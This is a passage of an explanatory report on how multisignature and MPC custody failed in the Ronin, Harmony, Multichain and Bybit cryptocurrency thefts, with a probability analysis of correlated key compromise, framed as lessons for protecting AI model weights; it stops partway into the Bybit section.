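# Failures of multisignature and multi-party computation custody in cryptocurrency thefts, and what they teach about guarding AI model weights

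## How the power to move cryptocurrency is split, and what the splitting is meant to prevent

Cryptocurrency custody is the safekeeping of the secret numbers that control digital money such as bitcoin and ether. A blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, records who owns what, and whoever holds the right secret can move the funds. Because a thief with one stolen secret could take everything it controls, exchanges, investment funds and other large holders divide the power to move money among several people or machines and require a minimum number of them to act together. The two main ways to do this are multisignature (multisig) wallets, which require several separate signatures before releasing funds, and multi-party computation (MPC) wallets, in which several parties jointly produce one signature.

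*SoK*, a survey of wallet design (Erinle, Kethepalli and colleagues, 2023; updated edition runs to 2024), covers 84 incidents since 2012 that cost $5.4 billion and involved all kinds of wallets. Some of the largest thefts emptied wallets whose owners had split the keys. These thefts are relevant to AI developers, who could split the keys that protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.

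### Keys, signatures and the ledger

A private key is a very large random number. Software computes a public key from it, then applies a hash function, which reduces any data to a short fingerprint, to get an address where others can send funds. Nobody can feasibly run these steps backwards, so the owner can publish the address safely. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US securities regulator, compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address, but notes that nobody can change or replace a private key. An owner who suspects that someone has copied it can only try to move the funds to a new address before that person does. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) describes that race as a bidding war, in which each side offers the network higher fees to process its own transfer, and counts the wallet as already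 lost.

A wallet is the software or device that manages an owner's keys. To make a payment, it creates a transaction that names the recipient, the amount and a serial number. This is the payload, the exact data that the signature will authorise. The wallet hashes the payload and combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the payload, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount changes. A valid signature proves that someone used the key on that data, but not who they were or whether they had read the data first.

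Once the network's computers have checked the signature and added the transaction to the ledger, the payment is confirmed, and normally nobody can reverse it. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study on the website of Japan's financial regulator, contrasts this with centrally run systems, where an administrator can edit records and reset accounts. No administrator can cancel a blockchain transfer, even an obviously criminal one. One partial exception is that a token's issuer can sometimes freeze it, if the issuer acts before the thief swaps it for something else. Eyal points out that bank customers have insurance against theft and can revoke a stolen credential. Cryptocurrency holders have neither protection, so nearly all their security has to come before the signature.

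Holders manage this risk partly by separating money they need immediately from money they don't. An exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency for customers, has to pay withdrawals at any hour, so it uses hot wallets, which sign automatically with keys on internet-connected machines. It can keep its reserves in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline and need people to operate them. But a hardware wallet, a small device that signs without connecting to the internet, typically needs a separate online device to create and send the transaction, as Erinle and colleagues note. An intruder on the online device can't read the key but may be able to choose what it signs.

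Bridges concentrate funds for a different reason. Blockchains can't read each other's ledgers, so a user who wants to spend ether on another chain deposits it with a bridge, which locks the ether and issues a matching token on the other chain. In many bridges, a group of operators, usually called validators, sign statements that a deposit or return has taken place. The locked deposits accumulate, and a quorum (the required minimum number of validators) can release all of them. Deloitte Tohmatsu lists bridges, user interfaces and key management among the centralised components that are becoming single points of failure in a supposedly decentralised industry.

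### Two ways to split the power to sign

Both kinds of split follow a threshold rule, written t-of-n, under which any t of n keys, or any t of n shares of one key, are enough to authorise an action. In a 2-of-3 wallet, two of the three holders must approve.

On Ethereum, a multisig is usually a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that controls funds according to its own code. The best-known one is Safe, which OpenZeppelin's developer guide *Multisig Account* describes as a standard for securing valuable assets. According to Safe's documentation, the contract has no private key. It stores a list of owners' addresses and a threshold. When someone submits a transaction, the contract recomputes the hash from the submitted details and executes the transaction only after checking that each signer is a current owner, each signature is valid, and the number of approvals meets the threshold.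 Owners can also enable a module, a separate contract that moves funds through the Safe without any owner's signature, so the documentation warns that modules are security-critical.

An MPC wallet has one private key, which no machine ever holds whole. Older secret-sharing schemes also split the key, but somebody had to reassemble it to sign, and an infected computer could then copy all of it. In a threshold signature scheme, each party keeps its share, and a required number of them exchange messages to compute a signature jointly. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a request for designs from the US standards institute, describe this as a computation that emulates the ordinary algorithm without combining the key in any single place. It stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties does not exceed a set limit. Consumer wallets use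 the same idea. Zengo, an example given by Erinle and colleagues, keeps one part of the key on the company's server and the other on the user's phone.

Outsiders can see how control is split in a multisig but not in an MPC wallet. Anyone can read a multisig's owner list and threshold on the blockchain and see which owners approved each payment. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper that compares custody designs, counts this attribution among the multisig's strengths and notes that its policy is public code applied to public identities. A thief can also read the list and learn how many keys are needed. An MPC wallet produces one signature under one public key. The standards institute NIST aims for threshold-produced signatures to pass the same verification as ordinary ones, so an observer can't distinguish a 3-of-5 arrangement from one person with one key.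 A customer has to rely on the custodian's account of the split. After a theft, the blockchain shows that a valid signature existed, and investigators have to work out from the parties' own logs which shares made it.

Multisignature and MPC wallets also differ in how they change signers. In a Safe, adding or removing an owner takes a transaction that the current owners approve at the current threshold. It costs a network fee, leaves a public record and keeps the account's address the same. After an owner is removed, a thief can't use that owner's key to approve the account's transactions. The parties to an MPC wallet can instead run a protocol that deals out new shares of the same key, with no fee and no record on the blockchain. Because the key stays the same, anyone with t of the old shares can still recover it, whether the holders kept copies or a thief collected the shares earlier. Replacing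 signers therefore protects an MPC wallet only if enough of the old shares are deleted, and no outsider can check that.

Multisig and MPC wallets also enforce spending rules in different places. A Safe can have a guard, a contract that runs checks before and after each transaction. A blockchain that receives only an MPC wallet's finished signature can't enforce limits on how the parties produced it, so the custodian's own software has to. The choice of technique makes little difference once a thief has t keys or t shares. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* equates compromising t keys of a multisig with total compromise, and Eyal's model treats separate keys and parts of one key alike.

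### One withdrawal, and where it can go wrong

Suppose a customer asks an exchange to send 2 ether to an outside address. Deloitte Tohmatsu charts how such a payment normally moves from instruction to unsigned data, signature and broadcast, and marks where attackers get in. Adding a policy check, a rule that software enforces before any signature, brings the number of steps to five.

A transfer starts as a request from the customer's app, or from a program that uses an access key the exchange has issued. A thief who phishes the customer or steals the access key can also send a request, but can take no more than the customer's balance. The exchange runs a signing service, internal software that accepts transfer requests and has them signed. An intruder inside the exchange's network may be able to send this service requests that no customer made, so the potential loss is far larger.

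The next step is a policy check, in which software compares the request with the customer's balance, a daily limit and perhaps a list of approved addresses. It may also require a second person's approval for large sums. An attacker can take over the account of an administrator who edits these rules, or can bypass the check if the signing service also accepts requests that have not passed it.

The software then builds the payload and, where people have to approve it, displays it to them. The program can build the wrong payload, or the screen can show something other than what it built. Besides a recipient and an amount, a Safe transaction carries a block of encoded data, typically a call to a function of another contract, which few people can read unaided. Signers tend to rely on a summary in a web page, and if they can't check it against the payload on a screen they trust, they are blind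 signing. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security firm Trail of Bits published on the day of that theft with a provisional account of how the intruders got in, listed three thefts in eight months in which attackers made what users saw differ from what they signed.

A hot wallet's program signs with nobody watching, so a thief can either copy the key or feed the program a bad payload. A cold wallet's key is harder to copy, but someone can steal the device, bribe its keeper or slip false data into what the keeper signs. Splitting protects the signing step because the thief now needs t keys. The protection is much weaker if all t signers look at the same falsified page, or if t automatic signers all take instructions from the same service.

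A thief can do the least at broadcast, when the signed transaction is sent to the network. They can delay or suppress a payment but can't redirect it, because any change to the payload breaks the signature. The contract's code then runs, and a bug in it can lose the money even if every signature is valid.

Deloitte Tohmatsu found that the attackers in some recent cases stole no signing key. They tampered with interfaces, with the code that generates unsigned transactions or with production programs, so that the legitimate signing process authorized the theft. Deloitte Tohmatsu identifies four routes into that process: the exchange's own developers and operators, vendors and contractors, maintainers of open-source libraries, and the developers of an outside wallet system. In one of its examples, an attacker phishes a library developer's account and publishes a malicious version of the library.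 A wallet provider includes it in a normal update, which compromises the software of every signer who uses that wallet, and the exchange signs without noticing.

### The promise in numbers

Splitting is meant to guard against both theft and lost keys, but requiring more keys to move funds makes theft harder and lockout more likely. Eyal's model puts each key in one of four states: safe, lost, leaked (the owner and a thief both have it) or stolen (only the thief has it). A wallet fails if the owner can't assemble enough keys or if a thief can. Requiring all five of five keys makes theft very hard, but if each key has a 1% chance of being lost, the owner has a 4.9% chance of being locked out. Intermediate thresholds balance the two risks, and Eyal found that the common 2-of-3 rule is the best possible three-key wallet across a wide range of settings.

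For theft alone the arithmetic is short. Suppose that over some period a thief obtains each of n keys with probability p, and that each theft is independent of the others. The chance that the thief ends up with a quorum is

P = Σ (from k = t to n) C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k keys out of n. The formula adds up the chances of losing exactly t keys, exactly t + 1, and so on up to all n. Take p = 1%. In a 2-of-5 wallet there are ten possible pairs, and the thief gets exactly one given pair with probability 0.01² × 0.99³, so the pairs contribute 0.00097. Larger hauls add about 0.00001. The total is 0.00098, or about 1 in 1,000. A 5-of-9 wallet has 126 possible sets of five, but each requires five separate thefts, and the total falls to about 1.2 in 100 million. That is some 80,000 times safer than 2-of-5, for the price of four more keys and a bit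 more trouble at each payment.

A single event could also expose every key at once, such as a poisoned update to software that all the signers run, or an intruder in the one company that administers all the keys. If the probability of such an event is c, assumed here to be 0.5%, the chance of losing a quorum becomes c + (1 − c)P.

| Wallet | Independent thefts only (p = 1%) | With a 0.5% event that exposes every key |
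|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% (1 in 100) | 1.5% (1 in 67) |
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% (about 1 in 1,000) | 0.6% (1 in 167) |
| 5-of-9 | 0.0000012% (about 1 in 82 million) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |

The shared event accounts for five-sixths of the risk to the 2-of-5 wallet and practically all of the risk to the 5-of-9 wallet. Moving from 2-of-5 to 5-of-9 now cuts the risk by only about a sixth, and the 5-of-9 wallet is about three times as safe as a single key. In the first column, those gains were 80,000-fold and more than 800,000-fold.

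People who work with the formula know about this gap. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026), a paper on attestations among AI agents, proves that the same sum is an upper bound on an attacker's chances if compromises are independent, signatures can't be forged, and honest signers never vouch for something false. It notes that the bound does not cover shared sources or honest signers who have been deceived. Eyal assumed independence "for simplicity" and left correlated faults to later work, giving the examples of a user who keeps two keys in the same place and two employees who defect together.

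Nobody has measured the 1% or the 0.5%. Eyal says that studies of how often keys fail are "critically missing", and he means ordinary single-key faults, which are surely easier to count than rare shared ones. But the conclusion would hold even if the 0.5% were far too high. For the 5-of-9 wallet, a shared event with a probability of only 1 in 82 million would match the risk from all the independent thefts combined.

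## The Ronin bridge, March 2022: five of nine keys within reach of one company

On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar, from the bridge between Ethereum and Ronin. Ronin is a blockchain that the studio Sky Mavis launched in 2021 for *Axie Infinity*, a game whose players earned and traded tokens so often that they needed cheap, fast transactions. The bridge released money only if five of its nine validators signed, and the thieves obtained all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis.

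Dollar figures for the loss vary with the price of ether. *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* (2022), an analysis by the blockchain monitoring provider Forta Network, values the stolen ether alone at about $519 million at the time of the theft. Six days later, when Sky Mavis disclosed the theft, Locke (2022), in *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars*, put the total loss at $622 million.

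To move ether back to Ethereum, a player submitted the validators' signatures to the Ethereum contract that held the locked deposits. Those deposits totaled nearly $3.6 billion before the theft, by Forta's estimate. The contract could check that five validators had signed, but not that the player had handed in the matching tokens on Ronin.

Sky Mavis explained the threshold in Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), which it published on 29 March and updated until June. It chose five because some nodes, the machines that validators run, fell behind the chain or got stuck while synchronising. A higher threshold would have made withdrawals wait for those machines.

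### One employee, four keys

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. In its post-mortem of 27 April, Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company wrote that its staff were under constant spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person) and that one employee had fallen victim. The attackers used that employee's access to enter the company's IT infrastructure and from there reached the validator nodes.

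The post-mortem does not describe how the intruder got from the employee's access to the nodes, or whether each node had its own administrator and credentials. Any separation between the four nodes did not stop one intruder from reaching them all. In the alert, Sky Mavis also promised to move its nodes to infrastructure "completely separated" from the old, which suggests that the four had shared a good deal of infrastructure.

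Sky Mavis never confirmed how the attackers deceived the employee. The best-known account comes from The Block's July 2022 news report *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto*, which relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said that recruiters for a nonexistent company had approached Sky Mavis staff, through LinkedIn according to one of them. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received a very generous offer in a PDF that carried spyware. Sky Mavis declined to comment. The story fits what the company did confirm, but the details of the fake employer, the PDF and the engineer's seniority come only from those two people.

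The US government named the culprits sooner. On 14 April the FBI said its investigation had confirmed that Lazarus Group and APT38, which it described as cyber actors associated with North Korea, were responsible (UPI, 2022). The Treasury Department added the Ethereum address that had received the money to its sanctions list the same day (Daniel, 2022, *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists*).

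### The permission that nobody revoked

Four signatures were not enough to release any funds. The fifth came from a validator that belonged to the Axie DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group set up to support the game's ecosystem that makes decisions by its members' votes. Sky Mavis counted this validator as a third party's.

In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help it distribute transactions with no network fee for players. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist that let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list. When the attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems about three months later, they found that the company's node for fee-free transactions could still obtain the DAO validator's signature, and they used it to sign the withdrawals.

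Sky Mavis described this step in two ways. In one passage of the Ronin alert, it wrote that the attackers had hacked five private keys, and Forta also counted a fifth stolen key. In another passage, Sky Mavis wrote that the attackers had abused the fee-free node "to get the signature for the Axie DAO validator". The second description is more detailed, and if it is right, the attackers may never have held the DAO's key. Better storage for that key would then have made no difference, because the validator's software would sign whatever arrived from Sky Mavis.

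The permission was too broad as well as too old. It was meant to spare players a small fee, but it could also be used to approve a withdrawal of more than $500 million. If the DAO had limited it to fee-free transactions, the forgotten entry would have been harmless to the bridge. An expiry date at the end of December would have ended the permission without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

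Outsiders also cannot see this kind of delegation. Anyone reading the Ethereum contract between November and March would have found the same nine validators and the same threshold of five. The allowlist was in the parties' own systems, and Forta noted that outsiders could neither see the bridge's signing activity on the Ronin side nor run a node.

### Six days without an alarm

The attackers emptied the bridge of ether and USDC in two transactions. The contract accepted both as ordinary withdrawals because the five signatures were valid. Sky Mavis learned of them on 29 March, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

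In its post-mortem, Sky Mavis attributed the delay to having no proper system for tracking large outflows. Pooling deposits in the bridge also helped hide the loss. The thieves took the ether that backed players' balances on Ronin but not the tokens themselves, so the balances did not change. The shortage had no visible effect as long as people deposited ether or withdrew only small amounts. Forta reported that users kept using the bridge throughout, and deposited several thousand more ether and USDC after the theft.

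Comparing the two ledgers would have exposed the fraud at once, because 173,600 ether had left the bridge on Ethereum and nobody had handed in matching tokens on Ronin. Forta says its general-purpose detectors raised two alerts on the day, the first at 13:46 UTC for an unusually high network fee and another minutes later for the size of a transfer. It concedes that such alerts are noisy but calls them highly abnormal for this bridge. Forta has an interest in showing that monitoring works. An alert about a completed withdrawal could not have brought the money back, but it could have protected later deposits and the bridge's holdings of AXS, the game's own token, which Forta valued at almost $3 billion. The attackers had enough signatures to take the AXS too, and Forta guessed that they either overlooked it or doubted they could sell so much.

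### One breach where the design assumed five

A 5-of-9 rule forces a thief to breach five parties only if nine separate parties hold the keys. At Ronin, Sky Mavis held four, so from the start a thief needed to breach only Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators. The leftover permission also gave Sky Mavis access to the DAO's signature, so breaching Sky Mavis alone was enough.

The table uses the independence formula from the previous section, with the same illustrative 1% chance that a thief breaks into any given operator. It counts each validator outside Sky Mavis as a separate operator.

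| Who controlled the signatures | Separate breaches needed | Chance that a thief gets a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9, nine separate operators | 5 | about 1 in 82 million |
| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis runs four | 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis runs four and can obtain the DAO's signature | 1 | about 1 in 100 |
| 8 of 9, Sky Mavis runs four, permission revoked | 5 | about 1 in 2 billion |

The 1% is probably too low for a company whose staff constantly received spear-phishing messages, but the ratios matter more. Concentrating four keys in one company made a theft about 40,000 times more likely, and the forgotten allowlist entry made it another 20 times more likely.

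If the attackers copied the DAO's key from the DAO's own machine, the count would rise to two. But Sky Mavis wrote that the attackers got the fifth signature once they had access to Sky Mavis's systems, and it described no separate break-in at the DAO.

On 31 March, Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause. Adding validators helps only if other people run them and the threshold rises too. If there had been 18 validators, with eight at Sky Mavis, two at the DAO and a threshold of ten, the same intrusion would have worked. Thieves exploited a similar concentration at the Harmony bridge later that year.

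### What became of the remedies

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight on the day it disclosed the theft. As the last row of the table shows, an attacker would then need the five separate breaches that the old rule had implied, provided that the DAO's permission was gone. But any two stuck nodes out of nine could now halt withdrawals, which was the problem Sky Mavis had been avoiding. The actions listed in the alert and the post-mortem include new nodes, staff training, work-only devices, audits, rewards of up to $1 million for people who report bugs, and a "zero-trust" policy of verifying every connection, which might have caught the old permission. Neither list mentions an expiry date for delegated signing.

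The number of validators rose slowly. Forta counted 10 on 20 April 2022, four of them still at Sky Mavis. A week later Sky Mavis reported 11 and set a target of 21 within three months and a long-term goal of more than 100.

When Ronin reopened the bridge on 28 June, after one internal and two external audits, the most important change was new limits on withdrawals. Withdrawals under $1 million needed signatures from 70% of validators, and larger ones needed 90%. For withdrawals of $10 million or more, a person also had to review the request over seven days. Withdrawals below $10 million were subject to a daily limit of $50 million. These rules would have held the 2022 theft for review for longer than it had gone unnoticed. A thief with enough signatures could still have taken some $300 million in six days by keeping each withdrawal under $10 million, so the bridge needed monitoring as well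 as limits.

Sky Mavis covered its users' losses, partly from a $150 million funding round led by the exchange Binance. The Axie DAO's treasury went without 56,000 ether, almost a third of the amount stolen, while Sky Mavis tried to recover it. By May 2026 the authorities had recovered about $36 million, according to The Block's *From hack to OP Stack* (2026): $30 million by US law enforcement and the tracing firm Chainalysis, and $5.7 million by Norway.

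The limits proved useful on 6 August 2024, when the bridge failed again, this time without a stolen key. Its governors, the group that votes on changes, had approved an upgrade that morning. The contract gave each bridge operator a voting weight and required a withdrawal to carry a set share of the total. Three Sigma, a security firm, found that the upgrade had left the total at zero. This made the required share zero too, so the contract accepted withdrawals that no validator had signed. Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024) confirmed this with a test in which a withdrawal using fake credentials succeeded, then failed once the weights were set.

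An automated trading program found the flaw 48 minutes after the upgrade and took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, worth $11.8 million, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). The bridge held more than $850 million, but these were the largest amounts it allowed in a single transaction. The program's operators returned the money for a $500,000 reward. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, much faster than the six days it took to discover the 2022 theft, but the warning again came from outside, this time from the people who had the money.

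The audits that followed led Ronin to stop running its own bridge. In October 2024 Ronin announced that its validators had chosen, with 10 of 13 votes, to replace the bridge with Chainlink's CCIP, a service in which several networks of operators check each transfer and a separate network monitors the result. By April 2025 Ronin had moved the remaining assets, worth at least $450 million, and retired the old bridge. In May 2026 the Ronin blockchain became a layer 2, a chain that relies on Ethereum for its security, and Ronin asked its governing validators to vote to give up their roles.

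## The Harmony and Multichain bridges, 2022 and 2023: separate keys under one operator

Sky Mavis did not run all of Ronin's validators, but at the next two bridges a single operator administered the machines that held the keys. Thieves took about $100 million from Horizon, the bridge of the US blockchain startup Harmony, on 23 June 2022, three months after the Ronin theft. In July 2023 about $126 million left Multichain, a service that linked many blockchains and had divided its signing key among at least 21 nodes.

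### Any two of Harmony's five keys

Horizon's contracts on Ethereum released locked tokens when any two of the five owners of a multisig wallet ordered it. Mudit Gupta, the security chief of Polygon, another blockchain company, worked this out from the public ledger within a day. "If any 2 addresses told it to transfer funds to someone, it did," he told The Block, in *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* (Kharif and Shukla, 2022) quoted the head of the security firm PeckShield, who counted four signers instead of five but agreed that two were enough.

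CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis* traces the first withdrawal through the contracts. An owner's address submitted a transaction, numbered 21106, to the multisig, and an owner's address then confirmed it. The multisig called the bridge's function for releasing ether with an amount, a recipient and a receipt number, and 13,100 ether went to the thieves. As at Ronin, the Ethereum contracts could not check for matching tokens on the other chain, so two approvals were enough to release the funds. CertiK counted twelve such transactions, the largest worth more than $41 million, and put the loss at about $97 million. The bridge had held about $330 million.

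Harmony announced the theft more than 14 hours after the first withdrawal, according to Rekt's *Harmony Bridge*. Rekt also notes that a commentator had publicly criticised the bridge's security in early April, shortly after Sky Mavis disclosed the Ronin theft.

### Two accounts of how the keys were exposed

In its first explanation of the theft, reproduced by the news site Security Affairs, Harmony said that it stored the private keys under two layers of encryption. One used a passphrase and the other a key management service, which holds master keys and decrypts data for programs that it recognises. "No single machine had access to multiple plaintext keys," Harmony wrote, but the attacker still reached and decrypted several keys.

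Gupta thought the attacker had found the keys in plaintext. According to Digital Money Box's *Harmony's $100M Hack Was Due to a Compromised Multi-Sig Scheme, Says Analyst*, he believed that the two addresses were hot wallets that processed ordinary bridge transfers, and that the attacker broke into the server or servers running them. He described the hot wallets and the way into the servers only as "likely", but stated the break-in and the plaintext keys as fact. He was inferring all this from outside, whereas Harmony knew its own systems but also had a reputation to protect.

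Howard (2026), in *Kill Chain*, went step by step through the summary of the incident that Harmony later published. Server logs showed someone studying the bridge's code from 2 June. On 17 June the attackers tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software on a laptop. Harmony thought this had let them read chat threads about operating the bridge, or see its private code. Harmony believed that a day later they exploited a flaw in a software package to learn the addresses of every server in its private cloud. They then gained backdoor access to one or more servers, and on 23 June they signed the withdrawals. Howard's reconstruction has no step in which the attackers decrypt a key. He calls the official story "thin" and says most of the account of events before the theft rests on Harmony's word alone.

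In January 2023 the FBI attributed the Harmony theft to the North Korean groups Lazarus and APT38 and said they had used malware called TraderTraitor, as The Record's *FBI* (2023) reported. The outlet also cited a researcher at the security firm SlowMist, who said Lazarus typically spreads the malware through fake job advertisements. That would fit Harmony's account that a developer was deceived, but Howard notes that neither the FBI nor the firms that traced the money published details of how the break-in worked.

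### Why encryption did not have to stop the intruder

A bridge's signers, like an exchange's hot wallets, are normally programs, and a program can't sign with an encrypted key. If the key is stored on disk under two layers of encryption, the program has to get the passphrase for one layer, have the key management service remove the other, and hold the decrypted key in memory while it signs. It has to be able to do this after every restart, often with nobody present.

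An intruder who takes over that server with the program's privileges can do the same things. They can read the key from memory, or they can find the passphrase where the program finds it and send the same request to the key management service, from a familiar machine with valid credentials. They may not need the key at all if the program will sign a transaction they give it. Encryption at rest, meaning encryption of stored data, protects against someone who steals a disk or copies a backup, but much less against someone operating the computer that uses the data.

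Harmony's statement and Gupta's hypothesis therefore differ less than they seem to. If Gupta was right, the intruder only had to open a file, whereas Harmony's account requires some further steps that the server was already equipped to carry out. Hardware that signs without releasing the key would have prevented copying, but an intruder could still have asked it for signatures. To refuse fraudulent requests, the signer would have needed an independent check, which the intruder could not change, of the tokens handed in on Harmony's chain.

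The claim that no machine held two plaintext keys matters more, because it means the attackers had to break into at least two machines. That is a real obstacle if each machine has a different administrator, but Harmony stored the keys itself, and a developer's credentials may have opened several of its servers. Within days, Sophos' *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys* asked whether one common cause had exposed both keys, and noted that multiple factors add no security if they share a point of failure. The accounts that Sophos and Howard examined contain no clear answer from Harmony.

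Harmony responded by raising the threshold from two keys to four. How much this helped depends on how easily an intruder can move between servers. Suppose five servers hold one key each, and an intruder who controls one server can enter each of the other four with independent probability q. The chance of reaching a quorum is then as follows.

| Chance of entering each further server (q) | 2-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
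|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | about 1 in 250,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 95% |

The values of q are illustrative. If q is 1%, as it might be for five unrelated operators, the new threshold makes a quorum about 10,000 times harder to reach. If q is 90%, which is plausible where one team manages all five servers with the same tools, the new threshold hardly matters. Sophos raised a different objection, that two of the five signers had already proved unreliable, so requiring four signatures amounted to requiring two good ones. That holds only if Harmony left the compromised keys in place. Halborn, another security firm, recommended more validators, as well as separate systems and passphrases, which would lower q.

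### Multichain: many shares in one cloud account

Multichain, formerly Anyswap, held its deposits in MPC wallets. Before the collapse, LlamaRisk's *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* described 21 nodes, with 39 in a test version of the next release, and called them external validators that each managed part of the key. LI.FI, which builds software for moving assets between blockchains, wrote that various organisations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes. The Fantom Foundation, which later sued, claimed that the project's user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", according to the Singapore High Court judgment by Mohamed Faizal (2024), *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*.

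On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. The rest of the team contacted the node operators and learned that someone had revoked their access keys to the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team's statement from that July, which explained that the node servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account". Nobody else on the team had access to that account, so they could not log on to the servers.

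The owner of a cloud account can normally stop any server in it, copy its disk, start the copy elsewhere and replace the login keys. Doing this to 21 servers takes little more effort than doing it to one. Encrypting the shares would have had the same weakness as at Harmony, because the nodes signed automatically and each needed a usable share. The security of threshold signing assumes that the parties are separate, but at Multichain anyone who controlled the account could in principle reach all the shares. One login would have been enough whether the rule required 11 of the 21 shares or all of them.

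The node operators may well have been separate people or institutions, as LI.FI described them, but they had been given logins to somebody else's computers, and whoever administered those computers could cancel the logins. As with any MPC wallet, outsiders could not see this on the blockchain. Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain* describes a separate flaw in Multichain's software, which the firm reported in December 2022. It let a single malicious node recover the whole key after one signing session.

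Keeping every share under a single account also removed the threshold's protection against lost keys. The Block reported that police took Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and mnemonic phrases, which are lists of words that restore a wallet's keys. On 30 May, according to a post carried by Binance, the team announced that it could not contact him. Blockworks' *Multichain CEO Missing, Stablecoin Issuers Reportedly Detained in China* reported that the team also could not reach the servers it needed for maintenance. Zhaojun's detention cut the team off from every share at once, while anyone who could get into his account could still use them all.

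The team's statement is the main evidence for this arrangement. The admission is more believable because it contradicts what Multichain had told its users. But it blamed a man who could not reply, and nobody outside the project has published the account records.

### Who moved Multichain's money

Large withdrawals began on 6 July 2023, or 7 July in Asia. The analytics firm Chainalysis put them at about $126 million, of which $120 million came from the bridge to the Fantom blockchain, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. Mohamed Faizal's judgment puts the total at over $127 million, and Multichain put it at $130 million.

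According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the team said that Zhaojun's sister had given it access to his home computer, where it found stored credentials and used them to keep the service running. The team attributed the "abnormal" withdrawals of 6 and 7 July to an unknown party, and said that the sister moved about $107 million more on 9 and 10 July to keep it safe. The authorities then detained her, and Multichain shut down. Crowdfund Insider's headline suggested that she might hold $220 million, roughly the total of the withdrawals and her transfers, but the team attributed only the later transfers to her.

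For the first, Chainalysis considered both an outside hack and a "rug pull", a theft by a project's own insiders. According to Unchained, Chainalysis believed the attacker must have gained control of enough MPC keys. That rules out few suspects, because every node was in one account. An outsider could have stolen the account's password, and a person with the seized devices or the home computer might also have been able to get in. The team wrote that access to the servers was "with Zhaojun and the police", but the team had used his home computer itself, and none of this shows who used the access.

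Harmony's attackers quickly swapped the stolen tokens for ether, which no company can freeze. Chainalysis noted that whoever emptied Multichain did not swap the USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. Experienced thieves usually would have, so this is weak evidence against a professional outside attack, but it does not distinguish an insider from a careless outsider.

The courts have not settled the question either. Fantom won a default judgment in January 2024 because Multichain's companies never appeared. It argued that the breach was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control, and it suspected that the assets had gone to a newly formed second company with the same director. The judge, Mohamed Faizal, made no finding on the merits and wrote that the facts came mainly from Fantom. His judgment does show how much people lost on the tokens that Multichain had issued against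 its deposits. Fantom's holding of these tokens fell in value from about $61,800 to $3,200 in ten weeks, and a witness explained that even the remainder reflected speculation that some money might come back.

Multichain's liquidators might recover some of the lost money. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (31 October 2025) reported that a New York bankruptcy court had ordered Circle to keep three wallets frozen while the liquidators, in Singapore, try to recover $63 million in USDC.

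## Bybit, February 2025: the signers approved a transaction they could not see

On 21 February 2025, three employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether out of a cold wallet. The wallet was a Safe, the kind of multisig contract described earlier, and it released funds when three of its six owners signed. The transaction actually gave thieves control of the whole wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) found that the thieves emptied it within 13 blocks, or about two and a half minutes, and put the loss at $1.46 billion. Most of that was ether, and the rest was in tokens that represent it. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then, with more than twice the loss at Ronin.

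The attackers used a single developer's laptop to break into the company that supplied the web page where Bybit's signers prepared and reviewed their transfers. Nobody stole a key from Bybit, and investigators found no intrusion into its systems. At Ronin and Harmony, by contrast, intruders broke into the machines that held or used the keys.

### One laptop and one script file

Most people use a Safe contract through Safe{Wallet}, a web application that builds each transaction, shows it to the owners, passes it to their hardware wallets and collects their signatures. Users' browsers download the application's code from storage that Safe rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so anyone who can change a file there can change what those browsers run.

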